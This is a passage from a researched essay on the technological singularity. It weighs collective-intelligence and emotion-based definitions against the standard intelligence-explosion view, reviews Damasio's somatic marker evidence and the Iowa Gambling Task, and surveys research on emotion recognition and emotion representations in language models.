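The history is less settled than the essay suggests. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The evidence for the later stages is stronger, since nobody doubts that language and writing let groups do what no individual could. But people invented bureaucracy without any change in their brains. AI developers can improve the groups and the minds in them at the same time, so history may be a poor guide to the result.

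The network scientist Petter Holme, who describes Evans and his colleagues as role models, raises another problem in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). Groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. Science now produces less per unit of effort, which he takes as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with the size of the group. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out, and AI agents trained on our knowledge would reach the same limit. Holme admits that nobody knows, and he distrusts all analogies with human society, including his own. He also hopes that research on groups of AI agents won't end up like quantum computing and fusion energy, where he thinks the people who promise breakthroughs have too much at stake to be trusted. Evans and his two colleagues all list a position at Google,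 but Holme doesn't accuse them of this.

The essay is least convincing when it claims that people will keep an important place. "Crucially, humans remain in the loop," Evans and colleagues write, but nothing in their argument guarantees it. They expect eight billion people to work alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and later trillions. People would then make up less than 1% of this society, and the agents might run it.

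Good's loop also doesn't need a single mind. It would work just as well with a hundred thousand AI agents dividing up the work of designing their successors, which is much closer to how AI companies now use agents. Evans and colleagues make a good case against picturing the singularity as a lone machine that suddenly wakes up and takes over, but the feedback that was supposed to drive the singularity could still run through many agents.

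### If the change is gradual

Some readers of the *Science* essay take it to mean that there will be no break. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post about the essay, Meyer says that AI extends the earlier sequence of language and writing without rupturing it, and he calls this "evolution."

It is strange to find evolution reassuring, since it has included mass extinctions and some abrupt changes. It doesn't imply that a singularity is unlikely, either. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) also reasons from evolutionary biology and sees an AI-driven singularity as a "grounded prospect".

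"Gradual" can mean either without sudden jumps or slow enough for people to keep up. Only the second meaning is a reason to relax, because change without jumps can still become extremely fast. The function 1/(1 − t), for example, rises smoothly but grows without bound as t approaches 1.

Earlier transitions were gradual in both senses. Writing is about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until the last century or so. This transition may also take time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid explosion inside the AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because firms have to reorganize their work and governments have to understand the technology. But the same article quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Science* essay, warning that our political, economic and legal institutions were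 not designed to absorb AI this quickly. His warning is close to the standard definition's claim that the world will change faster than people can follow.

Whether to call a gradual transition a "singularity" depends on how much of the original idea one wants to keep. Chalmers distinguishes a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite, from a loose one, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results. His core sense lies between them and requires only that machines build better machines, which in turn build better ones. A gradual transition does not fit the strict sense, which physics rules out anyway. It is compatible with the core sense, even if the process takes thirty years, involves millions of agents and has no clear starting date. But if this cycle weakens until AI improves only as fast as people fund it, then "singularity" means no more than "technological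 progress".

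## How do some definitions bring human emotion into the singularity?

Shannon Vallor objected to calling a machine superhuman when it has no feelings. Some writers go further and include emotion in their definitions of the singularity itself, but they have not agreed on one definition. Their proposals appear in remarks Ray Kurzweil has made over twenty years, a journal commentary, a futurist's blog post, a few papers on an open repository and an essay on a company website.

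The proposals involve emotion in different ways. Kurzweil and his critic Brett Lunceford ask whether machines will have emotions. The futurist Seth Harrell asks what happens when machines can read human emotions. Other writers place the threshold at a bond between a person and an AI. These possibilities are separate, since people can, for example, grow attached to a machine that neither has emotions nor reads them.

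### Kurzweil: emotion as the last human advantage

Kurzweil thinks emotion is the hardest part of intelligence. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013), he said that computers would already be ahead of us if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, but that people were still better at being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly. CNNMoney's *Computers will overtake us when they learn to love* (2016) reports him saying much the same in New York. When he predicted human-level computers by 2029, he meant computers with humour and "a loving sentiment" as well as logic.

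This confidence fits his theory of the brain. He told O'Keefe that the neocortex, which makes up about 80% of the human brain, consists of some 300 million small modules that all recognize patterns in the same way. If that is right, getting a joke and following a proof depend on the same basic method, and a machine that used it could learn to do both.

Kurzweil usually treats emotion as an ability. In *By 2029, computers will match human intelligence* (2013), another interview, he calls being funny or loving "very sophisticated behaviours". He wants computers to have these abilities so that they can interact helpfully with people, and because he thinks nobody can understand language without understanding emotion. We can test behaviour. For example, judges could exchange messages with a person and a machine, without knowing which was which, and say which was funnier or more comforting.

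Kurzweil made a much bigger claim in *A singularity q + a* (2005), when answering a question about God. He said that as systems evolve they become more capable of "higher emotions such as love", that love grows exponentially along with intelligence and beauty, and that the singularity will be an explosion of all these qualities. It is hard to know what would count as evidence for this, because love has no unit that would let us check whether it has doubled, as we can with computing power per dollar.

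Even Kurzweil treats emotion as a mark of human-level AI, which he expects sixteen years before the singularity. Neither of his definitions of the singularity requires machines to have emotions. In his 2005 piece, the singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people with unenhanced brains can't follow, which is close to the standard definition. That piece calls people's merger with technology "just the precursor", but his 2024 book defines the singularity as that merger.

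Kurzweil also mentions emotion when he describes what the merger will do for people. Noema reports that he expects brains connected to the cloud to be better at humour and at expressing love, as well as at logic. This is a prediction about one benefit of enhancement, and his singularity would still have happened if enhanced people became far more intelligent but no funnier.

### Lunceford: only a cyborg could surpass us

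The most developed argument about emotion comes from someone who doubts Kurzweil. Lunceford (2018), in *Love, Emotion and the Singularity*, takes up an earlier critique by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan. Logan had argued that computers have no emotion because they are not biological, and that the singularity is therefore "an impossible dream". Lunceford thinks it may be possible, but not for a purely digital machine. His argument goes roughly like this:

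1. Human thinking always involves emotion.
2. Emotion takes place in the whole body, not only in the brain.
3. A purely digital machine has no such body, so it can imitate human emotion but not have it.
4. A singularity that surpasses the full range of human cognition must therefore be partly organic. It must take the form of a cyborg, a combination of living body and machine.

He uses romantic love as his test case, citing brain-imaging research in which passionate love involves regions for reward, basic emotion, attention, body image and thinking about other people. Hormones such as oxytocin also matter, though the researchers he quotes warn that oxytocin isn't "the molecular equivalent of love". Early in a romance, each partner's hormones affect the other's. A program that copied only the brain would therefore leave out much of what love involves, including hormones and the other person's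 body.

He also asks why a machine would love at all. Human children need years of care, and love probably helped our ancestors stay together long enough to provide it. One study he cites found that love helps people stop thinking about attractive alternatives to their partners. A machine has no children to raise, and a need for companionship would probably make it less useful.

Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book that machines can merge into one and then separate again, and that humans call this falling in love. Lunceford joked that this sounds more like working for a corporation.

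Lunceford limits his argument to people who expect the singularity to emulate humanity, and he leaves open whether it should. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that AI built on a different plan from the human mind might have advantages, such as being better at modifying itself. AI that can modify itself well matters most for the standard definition. Good's loop doesn't require machines to feel anything, so Lunceford's argument gives no reason to think the loop would fail with such AI.

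Even against its intended target, the argument doesn't show that emotion needs an *organic* body rather than just a body, which a robot has. Lunceford could reply that a robot has no hormones, but then he would need to show that hormones matter because of what they are made of, not because of what they do. His evidence shows how love works in humans and suggests why it evolved, but it doesn't show that love couldn't work any other way. The argument also depends on whether thinking needs emotion, which is a separate question.

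Lunceford and Kurzweil are partly addressing different questions. When SoftBank introduced its robot Pepper, the company's chief executive said they were "giving it a heart". Lunceford answers that Pepper displays emotional cues because of its programming and feels nothing. Kurzweil could agree and still be right about 2029, since he usually makes claims about what machines will be able to do, which may not require them to feel anything.

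Kurzweil and Lunceford both expect humans to become cyborgs. At the New York event, according to CNNMoney, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson asked whether a computer would one day write a Nobel-winning novel and supplant even that part of being human. Kurzweil replied that we are going to combine with that intelligence. But in Kurzweil's 2005 account, the machine part does most of the thinking from the 2030s on, while Lunceford expects the organic part to keep what makes us human.

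Lunceford thinks his singularity would come slowly, "in the bodies of cyborgs everywhere", rather than through runaway growth. He thinks it may have begun already, since people have long extended their bodies with technology. This makes the threshold hard to find. A person with a brain implant already has human emotions, so we can't use those emotions to judge whether the person has surpassed other humans. Lunceford doesn't say how to measure that, and the most natural measure, what the person can now do, leads back to comparing abilities.

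### Harrell: machines that read us

Seth Harrell's proposal avoids the question of whether machines feel. *Affective Foresight: AI and the Emotional Singularity* (Harrell, 2023), a blog post for the Association of Professional Futurists, opens with a joke from a Werner Herzog documentary. Herzog remarks that machines can't fall in love, and an engineer replies that he wouldn't want a dishwasher too much in love with the refrigerator to wash the dishes. Harrell argues that feeling emotion and detecting it are different abilities, and that detection is the useful one.

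The technology is affective computing, which detects, interprets, simulates or responds to human emotion. Harrell thinks people are surprisingly bad at reading one another, partly because many of the signs are invisible. Sensors can pick up heart rate, body temperature, blood flow and the electrical activity of the brain. He reports that most engineers consider the current systems immature.

Harrell sorts possible futures along two axes. *Accuracy* is how often a system identifies an emotion correctly, and *variety* is how many different emotions it can identify. He concentrates on two of the four resulting combinations:

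| | Accuracy | Variety | What Harrell expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bearly" better | Above the human average | Limited | Smoother communication and stronger relationships, but people simplify their emotions |
| Full-spectrum | High | Every human emotion | Much deeper understanding, which might reduce wars and help with mental illness |

The first name comes from the joke about two people running from a bear, where each only has to outrun the other. A system slightly better than people at recognizing a few emotions would already be worth money. But people would then benefit from having emotions it could recognize. Harrell compares this to seeing, or feeling, only a few standard colours instead of the whole spectrum, and to people changing how they speak so that Siri or Alexa will understand them.

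This worry is the best idea in the post, and an example with invented numbers shows how it could work. Suppose a system recognizes six emotions with 90% accuracy but is always wrong about any others. If half of people's emotions are among the six, the system is right 45% of the time. If people then adapt until 90% of their emotions are among the six, it is right 81% of the time. A company that tracked only accuracy would report this as great progress, although nobody had improved the system.

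The result would be different if people simplified only what they *show*. A shop assistant who learned to smile for the camera while seething would make the system less accurate about feelings, even as it became more confident. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need other evidence of what people felt. The obvious way to get it is to ask them, though people aren't always right about their own feelings either.

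Harrell calls the end of this process an "emotional singularity", when AI that reads emotion has remade society in ways we can't understand and we depend on it for our "social survival". This change resembles the one Vinge had in mind, except that it doesn't come from a superior intellect. Our dependence is easier to observe than the change. Researchers could take the systems away from long-term users for a month and see whether those users misread their friends and colleagues more than people who had never used one.

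Harrell's scenario contains a feedback loop, although he doesn't present it as one. Simpler emotions make the systems more accurate, which attracts more users, who then have a reason to simplify their own emotions. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the systems can't recognize more emotions than people have. If people simplify enough, that number could fall to what the systems can already recognize. The loop could therefore change society a great deal before it stopped, but it could not produce the unlimited acceleration of an intelligence explosion.

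### The bond as the threshold

A third group of proposals locates the singularity in the interaction between a person and an AI. Mario Enrique Molina González's "empathic singularity" is a threshold at which long interaction between a human and an AI produces "relational intelligence". The person uses the AI as a tool until the interaction crosses this threshold and becomes "structurally generative", which seems to mean that it starts to produce things neither side brought to it. He emphasizes empathic feedback, a coherent shared narrative and symbols the two build together.

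His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users grew fond of. *The GPT-4o Phenomenon* (2023) describes a shift from using the model to relating to it, with users coming to see it as something like a person. (The date on the paper can't be right, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.)

People certainly do this. Harrell mentions a Google computer scientist who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was self-aware, and thinks its skill with emotional language was a large part of the reason. But what users attribute to a system is evidence about them, not about the system. If a bond produced a new kind of intelligence, the pair would be able to do something that the person could not do with an equally capable AI they had just met. Researchers could test this by giving some long-term users a fresh copy of their AI, without its memory of them, and comparing their results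 with those of users who kept the original, on problems that don't depend on personal history.

Christopher Swenson wants to replace the intelligence explosion, which he sees as a "vertical" loop of self-improvement, with a "horizontal" event, the relational singularity. He argues that when two minds interact deeply, they create a third entity, the relationship itself, which belongs to neither of them. These relationships then interact with one another, producing "exponential relational stacking" instead of exponential growth in intelligence.

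Swenson draws on the philosopher Martin Buber, who wrote about "the between", and on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which says that a tool can be part of a person's mind if they rely on it in the right way. The thesis is an awkward fit for Swenson because if a notebook can be part of my mind, the result is one larger mind rather than a third thing in addition to me and the notebook.

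Swenson's evidence is six months of close collaboration with five AI systems. He says the third entity can outlast a participant as long as the history of the interaction survives in some medium. But a language model bases its replies on the text it receives, so a new copy given the old conversations will probably respond in the same manner as before. This would happen whether or not a third entity existed, so it can't be evidence for one.

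The "stacking" does at least involve a claim about growth that we can examine. On the most generous reading, every pair of entities produces a new one, which can then form pairs itself. N entities form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the next round has N(N + 1)/2 entities in all. Starting from three, the totals are 6, 21, 231 and 26,796. This is faster than exponential growth, because each total is roughly half the square of the one before.

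Real relationships take time, though. If a deep relationship needs an hour a day, a person who is awake for sixteen hours can keep up at most sixteen, and eight billion people can keep up 128 billion. The growth stops there unless relationships can form without human attention, which would mean AI systems relating mostly to each other. Even if the number of relationships did explode, people wouldn't necessarily be able to do more, because in some groups the number of relationships is part of what makes it hard to get things done.

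Swenson seems aware of this danger, since he thinks the stacking can be destructive as well as constructive. He claims that the outcome depends on one variable, how much "unresolved internal friction" the human participants carry. Emotion enters his proposal here, if "friction" includes people's inner conflicts. For evidence about friction, he refers to his companion paper, *The Coherence-Friction Framework* (2026), which reports strong correlations, of about −0.8, in data on the governance of 205 countries, the health of 10,836 adults and the code of 31 software projects. The paper also sets out seven predictions and says what would count as failure, which most writing about the singularity doesn't do. But data on countries, blood tests and software don't show how a lonely or angry person will affect a chatbot, much less that friction is the only variable that matters.

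Aurelis' *Compassionate Open Singularity* (2025) describes a future in which humans and AI develop together, and compassion both keeps a powerful AI from dominating people and serves as the "engine" of its growth. Unlike the other writers who look for a bond between humans and AI, Aurelis keeps the idea of a self-improving superintelligence. It claims that compassionate AI is also the most efficient route to superintelligence, because AI without "depth" becomes brittle, but the essay gives no evidence for this. Aurelis is also promoting its own AI, Lisa, who says at the end of the essay that she is ready for the responsibility.

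Aurelis describes its singularity as a horizon that nobody ever reaches. Such a horizon can serve as an ideal but not as a threshold, so no observation could show whether the singularity had happened.

### Rival definitions or different events?

The proposals look less like rivals of the standard definition when we set their thresholds side by side.

| | Threshold | What we could observe | Runaway growth | Relation to the standard definition |
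|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Machines match human emotional ability | Judges' ratings of humour and warmth | Only later, from self-redesign | A stricter test of "human-level" |
| Lunceford | Part-organic beings surpass all of human cognition, including emotion | Implants and their effects, but not "surpassing" | No | A rival only if surpassing humans must include feeling |
| Harrell | Society depends on AI that reads emotion and changes beyond understanding | Accuracy, variety, how people cope without it | A loop with a ceiling | A different event |
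| Molina González | A human–AI bond produces a new kind of intelligence | Whether old pairs outperform new ones | Not part of the definition | A different event |
| Swenson | Human–AI relationships become entities and multiply | Conversations, but not the entities | Yes, in relationships | Meant as a replacement |
| Aurelis | None, since nobody reaches the horizon | Nothing decisive | Yes, with compassion as the engine | The same growth with a different cause |

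Only Swenson sets out to replace the intelligence explosion with something else. Harrell presents emotion as another pathway to a singularity, but he describes the endpoint as a society that can't manage without its emotion readers, not a superhuman intellect.

A simple remedy would be to use a separate name for each event. AI Magazine (2026) interviews a speaker who counts seven singularities. His technological singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, and his "ethical singularity" comes when machines gain consciousness and deserve moral consideration. Seven may be too many, and his social singularity, when humanity cures death, has little in common with the others except the scale of the change. But with separate names, people who hear that one has happened won't assume that the others have too.

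A hypothetical companion app shows how different the events are. It perfectly detects what its users feel, including the feelings they hide from themselves, and always finds the right reply. A billion people use it every day, but it can't write a program, design an experiment or prove a theorem.

Harrell's emotional singularity may well have happened in this world, since accuracy and variety are at their maximum and a billion people may no longer know how to comfort a friend without help. The app would have the emotional ability Kurzweil was waiting for. Its inability to do research wouldn't settle whether it is human-level, because most humans can't do research either. Molina González could count every user whose bond with the app had become generative, and Swenson might see a billion new entities. Lunceford would be unconvinced, because the app has no body and, in his view, feels nothing.

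Under the standard definition, the singularity hasn't happened, because the app hasn't surpassed human intelligence in general and can't improve itself. Only people can make it better, and its ability to read moods already has no room for improvement.

The app might speed up AI research indirectly by making the researchers happier. If that made them 10% more productive, and λ were 0.43 (one of the values implied by the guesses about Anthropic's staff), AI software would improve about 4% faster, since 1.1^0.43 is roughly 1.04. This one-time gain wouldn't grow as the software improves, so it couldn't start a feedback loop.

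The company that owned the app would still have enormous power. It would know when each of a billion people was lonely, frightened or easy to persuade, and could sell that knowledge or use it in an election. This danger is as serious as many that people associate with the singularity, and it doesn't require a machine smarter than humans.

The opposite case is a system that designs better versions of itself every month but can't tell grief from boredom. It would soon meet the standard definition but none of the emotional ones. If both machines are possible, then "AI surpasses human intelligence" and "AI masters human emotion" are separate events, and either could come first. The second machine might not be possible, though. A researcher has to care about some problems more than others and sense when an idea isn't working, and a machine may need something like emotion to do that. If so, the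 standard definition already implicitly requires it.

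## Does intelligence need emotion, and can a machine have it?

Lunceford argues that only a cyborg could surpass us because human-level thinking needs emotion and a purely digital machine can't have any. If both premises are true, the kind of AI that companies now build will never meet the standard definition of the singularity, however much computing power it gets. His argument fails if either premise is false. Most of the evidence that thinking needs emotion comes from people with brain damage, and it is weaker than its fame suggests. Whether a machine can have emotion depends a good deal on what counts as having it.

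### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes how people who were intelligent and successful before the injury still do normally on tests of IQ, memory, language and logic. But they have trouble planning a working day, choose unsuitable friends and partners, and lose money and social standing.

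These patients had also lost much of their emotion. Damasio and his colleagues measured how easily their skin conducted electricity. This conductance rises when a person sweats slightly, so it is a sign of arousal. The patients responded normally to a sudden loud noise but not to pictures of mutilated bodies, although healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded to the pictures.

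Damasio connected the two losses with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). It works roughly like this:

1. A person makes a choice, and the outcome produces an emotion, including bodily changes such as a racing heart.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When a similar situation comes up, the link brings back the bodily state.
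4. The state marks an option as good or bad, so the person can drop some options at once and reason about the rest.

Dropping options early saves a lot of work. A plan with five steps and ten options at each step has 100,000 (10^5) possible versions. If markers rule out eight of the ten options at each step, only 32 (2^5) versions are left. Damasio argued that without markers, the options look almost equal and the person has to reason through all of them, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

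A somatic marker may reach consciousness as a gut feeling or influence the choice without the person noticing. It can also bypass the body through what Damasio calls the "as if" loop, in which the brain areas that represent the body take on the pattern of an emotion such as fear while the body itself stays calm. He thinks people may use this shortcut more often than the loop through the body. So even on his account, good decisions need a signal that stands in for the body's reaction, but the body doesn't have to react at the time.

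### The Iowa Gambling Task

The patients' problems were obvious in daily life, but no laboratory test could detect them, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa invented a card game to test for them. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing how many turns there will be. Every card wins the player some money, and some also carry a penalty.

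| Deck | Win per card | Penalties | Total penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare, larger | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the original loan. Players can't calculate this as they go. The researchers asked volunteers with superior memory and IQ to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they couldn't give the net result for each deck.

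The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, came to prefer C and D, and stuck with them from about halfway through. The six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad decks, A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. When the researchers repeated the game with skin sensors, healthy players began to show a response in the roughly four seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and it grew as the game continued. The patients responded normally after losing money but not before choosing a card.

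*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (*Science*, 1997) makes the group's most famous claim, that healthy players produced the warning responses and began to favour the good decks before they could say which decks were good. The researchers interrupted the game to ask players what they had worked out.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions had been too vague. The group had asked players to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often don't mention things they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland gave the game to 20 students and asked them to rate each deck, estimate its expected winnings, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. At every check, most of the students could identify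 one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. Their answers were more reliable than their play, and those who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices. If so, we don't need unconscious markers to explain why they chose well.

The order of the cards causes another problem. The big penalties in Deck B come late, so players first learn that the deck is good and then have to unlearn it. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes an experiment in which Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the decks so that the bad ones no longer started well. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Perhaps they had lacked the ability to drop a habit once it stopped winning, rather than an emotional warning. *Immediate gain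 is long-term loss* (2008) lists a series of studies in which healthy people also kept preferring Deck B, apparently because it wins so often.

The skin-response findings haven't held up well either. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured knowledge and skin responses together and found that learning followed what players knew, not a difference in bodily signals. Wright and Rakow used a simpler two-option game in which the better option changed without warning. In two experiments with 36 people each, the responses before a choice did not reliably predict good choices. According to *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (2024), recent meta-analyses found a small anticipatory effect, which publication bias may have inflated. Wright and Rakow cite a search that found 3,999 articles mentioning the task, but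 only 20 studies that used these responses to test the hypothesis in healthy people.

It is also unclear how much the location of the damage matters. Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025) review conflicting studies in *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*. In some, patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did as badly as those with ventromedial damage. In one, only ventromedial patients did worse than healthy people, and in another, patients with prefrontal damage did no worse than healthy people. The patient groups ranged from 6 to 29 people, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

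The Iowa group (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that markers were never supposed to replace knowledge. Several of their patients worked out which decks were bad, said so, and still chose them, with no skin response beforehand. On this view, an emotional signal has to turn knowledge into a choice. The group adds that dropping a habit also needs such a signal, so trouble with unlearning would support the hypothesis. The review *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) likewise faults critics for treating markers as a substitute for reasoning.

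Damasio's best evidence is the patients who knew better and still chose badly, and a more detailed questionnaire can't undermine that evidence. But if his defenders allow markers to be conscious or unconscious, to bypass the body and also to account for failures to unlearn, it is hard to say what result of a card game would count against his theory.

Even if Damasio is right, his patients lost much of their emotion and kept their logic, language, memory and IQ. This suggests that a large part of intelligence survives without much emotion, and that the loss mainly harms personal and social decisions made under uncertainty. Sometimes the loss even helps, as Bechara and colleagues concede. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Damasio, gave people $20 and twenty chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to bet every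 time. Healthy people bet in 58% of the rounds. Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain bet in 84% and finished with more money.

Engineers have also found other ways to do a marker's job. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. Using what these networks had learned from past games, it could ignore most possible moves without working through them, as Damasio thinks people do.

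### Gros: choosing what to work on

Claudius Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, thinks an independent intelligence needs emotion to select its own goals. Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, calls selecting them with limited information, time and computing power the motivational problem. An animal has to divide its day among looking for food, resting, exploring and seeking company, whereas AlphaGo never had to decide whether to play Go.

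In principle, a machine could choose its actions by scoring every possible future with one formula and taking the action that leads to the best score. This works for chess, but Gros doubts that any intelligence could do it in the real world, because it would have only a tiny fraction of the information it needed and the calculations would be too much for any computer.

Gros thinks brains use an approximate solution instead. Nerve cells carry out thinking by firing quickly. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin act more slowly, spreading through large areas of the brain and changing its mode of operation. In one mode an animal concentrates on a task, and in another it is curious and easily distracted. Gros suggests that a mode is emotional if it has a preferred level. An angry person tries things that might make them less angry, and the brain rewards whatever works. Emotion then sets the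 goal for the moment, and reasoning works out how to reach it. For example, a father playing chess against his small daughter may use all his skill to lose without her noticing.

Gros concludes that any universal intelligence may need emotional control, and he speculates that superhuman machines would be "hyper-emotional".

This is a better argument than the one from brain damage because it gives a reason that would apply to machines as well as people. But Gros deliberately leaves out how emotions feel, and what remains is surprisingly easy to build. An AI research system could track how much it has recently read, tested and written up, with a target level for each, and always turn to whichever is furthest below its target. Such a system divides its own time to restore its preferred levels, which looks like a crude version of Gros's emotional control, though hardly anyone would call it emotional.

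Good's loop may not need even this much, because people could set the goal once, "design a better AI", and leave the system to choose only the steps. Gros himself expects specialized AI that pursues goals supplied by people to become extremely powerful, and he doubts that more independent kinds will ever compete with it commercially.

### Braga and Logan: no body, no curiosity

Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, attack the singularity from the other side. They grant that computers beat us at logic and calculation, but they deny that a computer can have emotions, and they think this keeps it below us for good. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

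1. Human intelligence includes curiosity, imagination, intuition, values and judgement as well as logic.
2. All of these depend on emotion and on having a self that wants things.
3. Computers feel no pleasure or pain, and have no chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, so they have no emotions.
4. Computers therefore have no drive or curiosity of their own, and they cannot exceed human intelligence.

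Braga and Logan argue that even if programmers could build curiosity into a machine, that curiosity could never be greater than human curiosity, because it would come from humans.

Braga and Logan's own paper contains a counterexample, a program that played Go against itself for three days and then beat the original AlphaGo in all 100 games. (They credit OpenAI, but DeepMind built the program.) They reply that, unlike life, a game is a closed system with fixed rules. That may be so, but none of the programmers could play Go nearly as well as the program did. If people can build a machine with more skill than they have, Braga and Logan need to explain why curiosity is different.

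The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder case for them. Braga and Logan say that logic can't generate new knowledge and that breakthroughs take imagination, which they think needs emotion. Yet AI has now solved problems that passionate and curious people had failed to solve. Rules determine whether a proof is valid, but they don't tell a mathematician which of the countless permitted steps will help, so these results can't be dismissed on the grounds that mathematics is a closed system. At least for mathematics, then, the two premises can't both be true. Either the model did this work without emotion, in which case some of the hardest thinking doesn't need it, or it had something that served the same purpose, in which case machines can have that.

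But Braga and Logan also quote Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. People posed the problems that OpenAI's model worked on and gave them to it, so its success doesn't show that a machine would have thought of those problems or found them interesting.

Braga and Logan admit that their list of human qualities is subjective, and that they may be defining a *humane* form of intelligence. They compare ranking human and machine intelligence to ranking apples and oranges. If that is right, it also undermines their claim that machines must stay below us. They accept that a singularity that doesn't duplicate human intelligence is "altogether possible". Good described roughly this kind of singularity, since his machine only has to outdo people, not resemble them.

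Signorelli (2017), in *Can Computers overcome Humans?*, agrees that a machine would need emotional intelligence to surpass us, and asks whether it could dance better than we do. Unlike Braga and Logan, he thinks a conscious machine might be possible. But he expects consciousness to interfere with the machine's processing, much as emotion interferes with human reasoning, so it would have its own limitations. If he is right, a company that wants a superhuman machine researcher has a good reason not to make it conscious.

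### Four ways to have an emotion

When people disagree about whether machines have emotions, they are often talking about different things. A system may recognize emotion in others, express it, have an internal state that works like an emotion, or feel something. These come apart even in familiar cases:

| | Recognizes emotion | Expresses it | Has a state that works like it | Feels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
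| Software that flags angry callers | Yes | No | No | Presumably not |
| A doll that cries when a child drops it | No | Yes | No | Presumably not |
| A poker player hiding panic | Often | No | Yes | Yes |
| An actor playing a furious king | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

AI does best at recognizing emotion, at least on written tests. In May 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues published the scores of six language models on five tests psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. In one question, a man's colleague steals his idea and is praised for it. Talking to his manager counts as a better response than silently resenting the colleague. The models averaged 81% correct, while people had averaged 56%. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for the same tests, and 467 people found them about as hard as the originals.

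These tests describe the whole situation in words, which suits a language model. They don't measure whether a model would notice that a friend's cheerful voice sounds forced. Someone who picks the best response in a test also may not act on it. Damasio's patients could still use their social knowledge in the laboratory, but it helped them little outside it.

Language models are also good at *expressing* emotion. In four experiments that Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues published in 2025, people rated AI's written replies to others' troubles as more compassionate than replies from humans, including trained crisis responders. This held even when the raters knew which replies came from AI. But people also care who wrote the reply. When Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies, those who were told that a human had written them found them more empathic.

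Braga and Logan thought a clever questioner could easily expose a machine by asking whether it had ever been in love or what gave it joy. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

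### States that work like emotions

A model could do all this by imitation, as the crying doll does. To find out whether it is doing more than that, researchers have to examine its internal workings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

It is plausible that language models develop some internal machinery for representing emotions. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, and keeping track of emotions helps with prediction because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. They then train the model to play an assistant. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* explains that this pushes the model to act like a character with human traits, and that it may use the same machinery to do so.

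A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the pattern in those numbers that goes with each of 171 emotion words:

1. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about, say, "desperate".
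4. They removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each word is an "emotion vector". The vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number. The vectors' activation changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

This shows that the model represents emotions as *concepts*, which isn't very surprising. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and they don't think emotions are special in this respect. The important question is whether the vectors affect what the model does.

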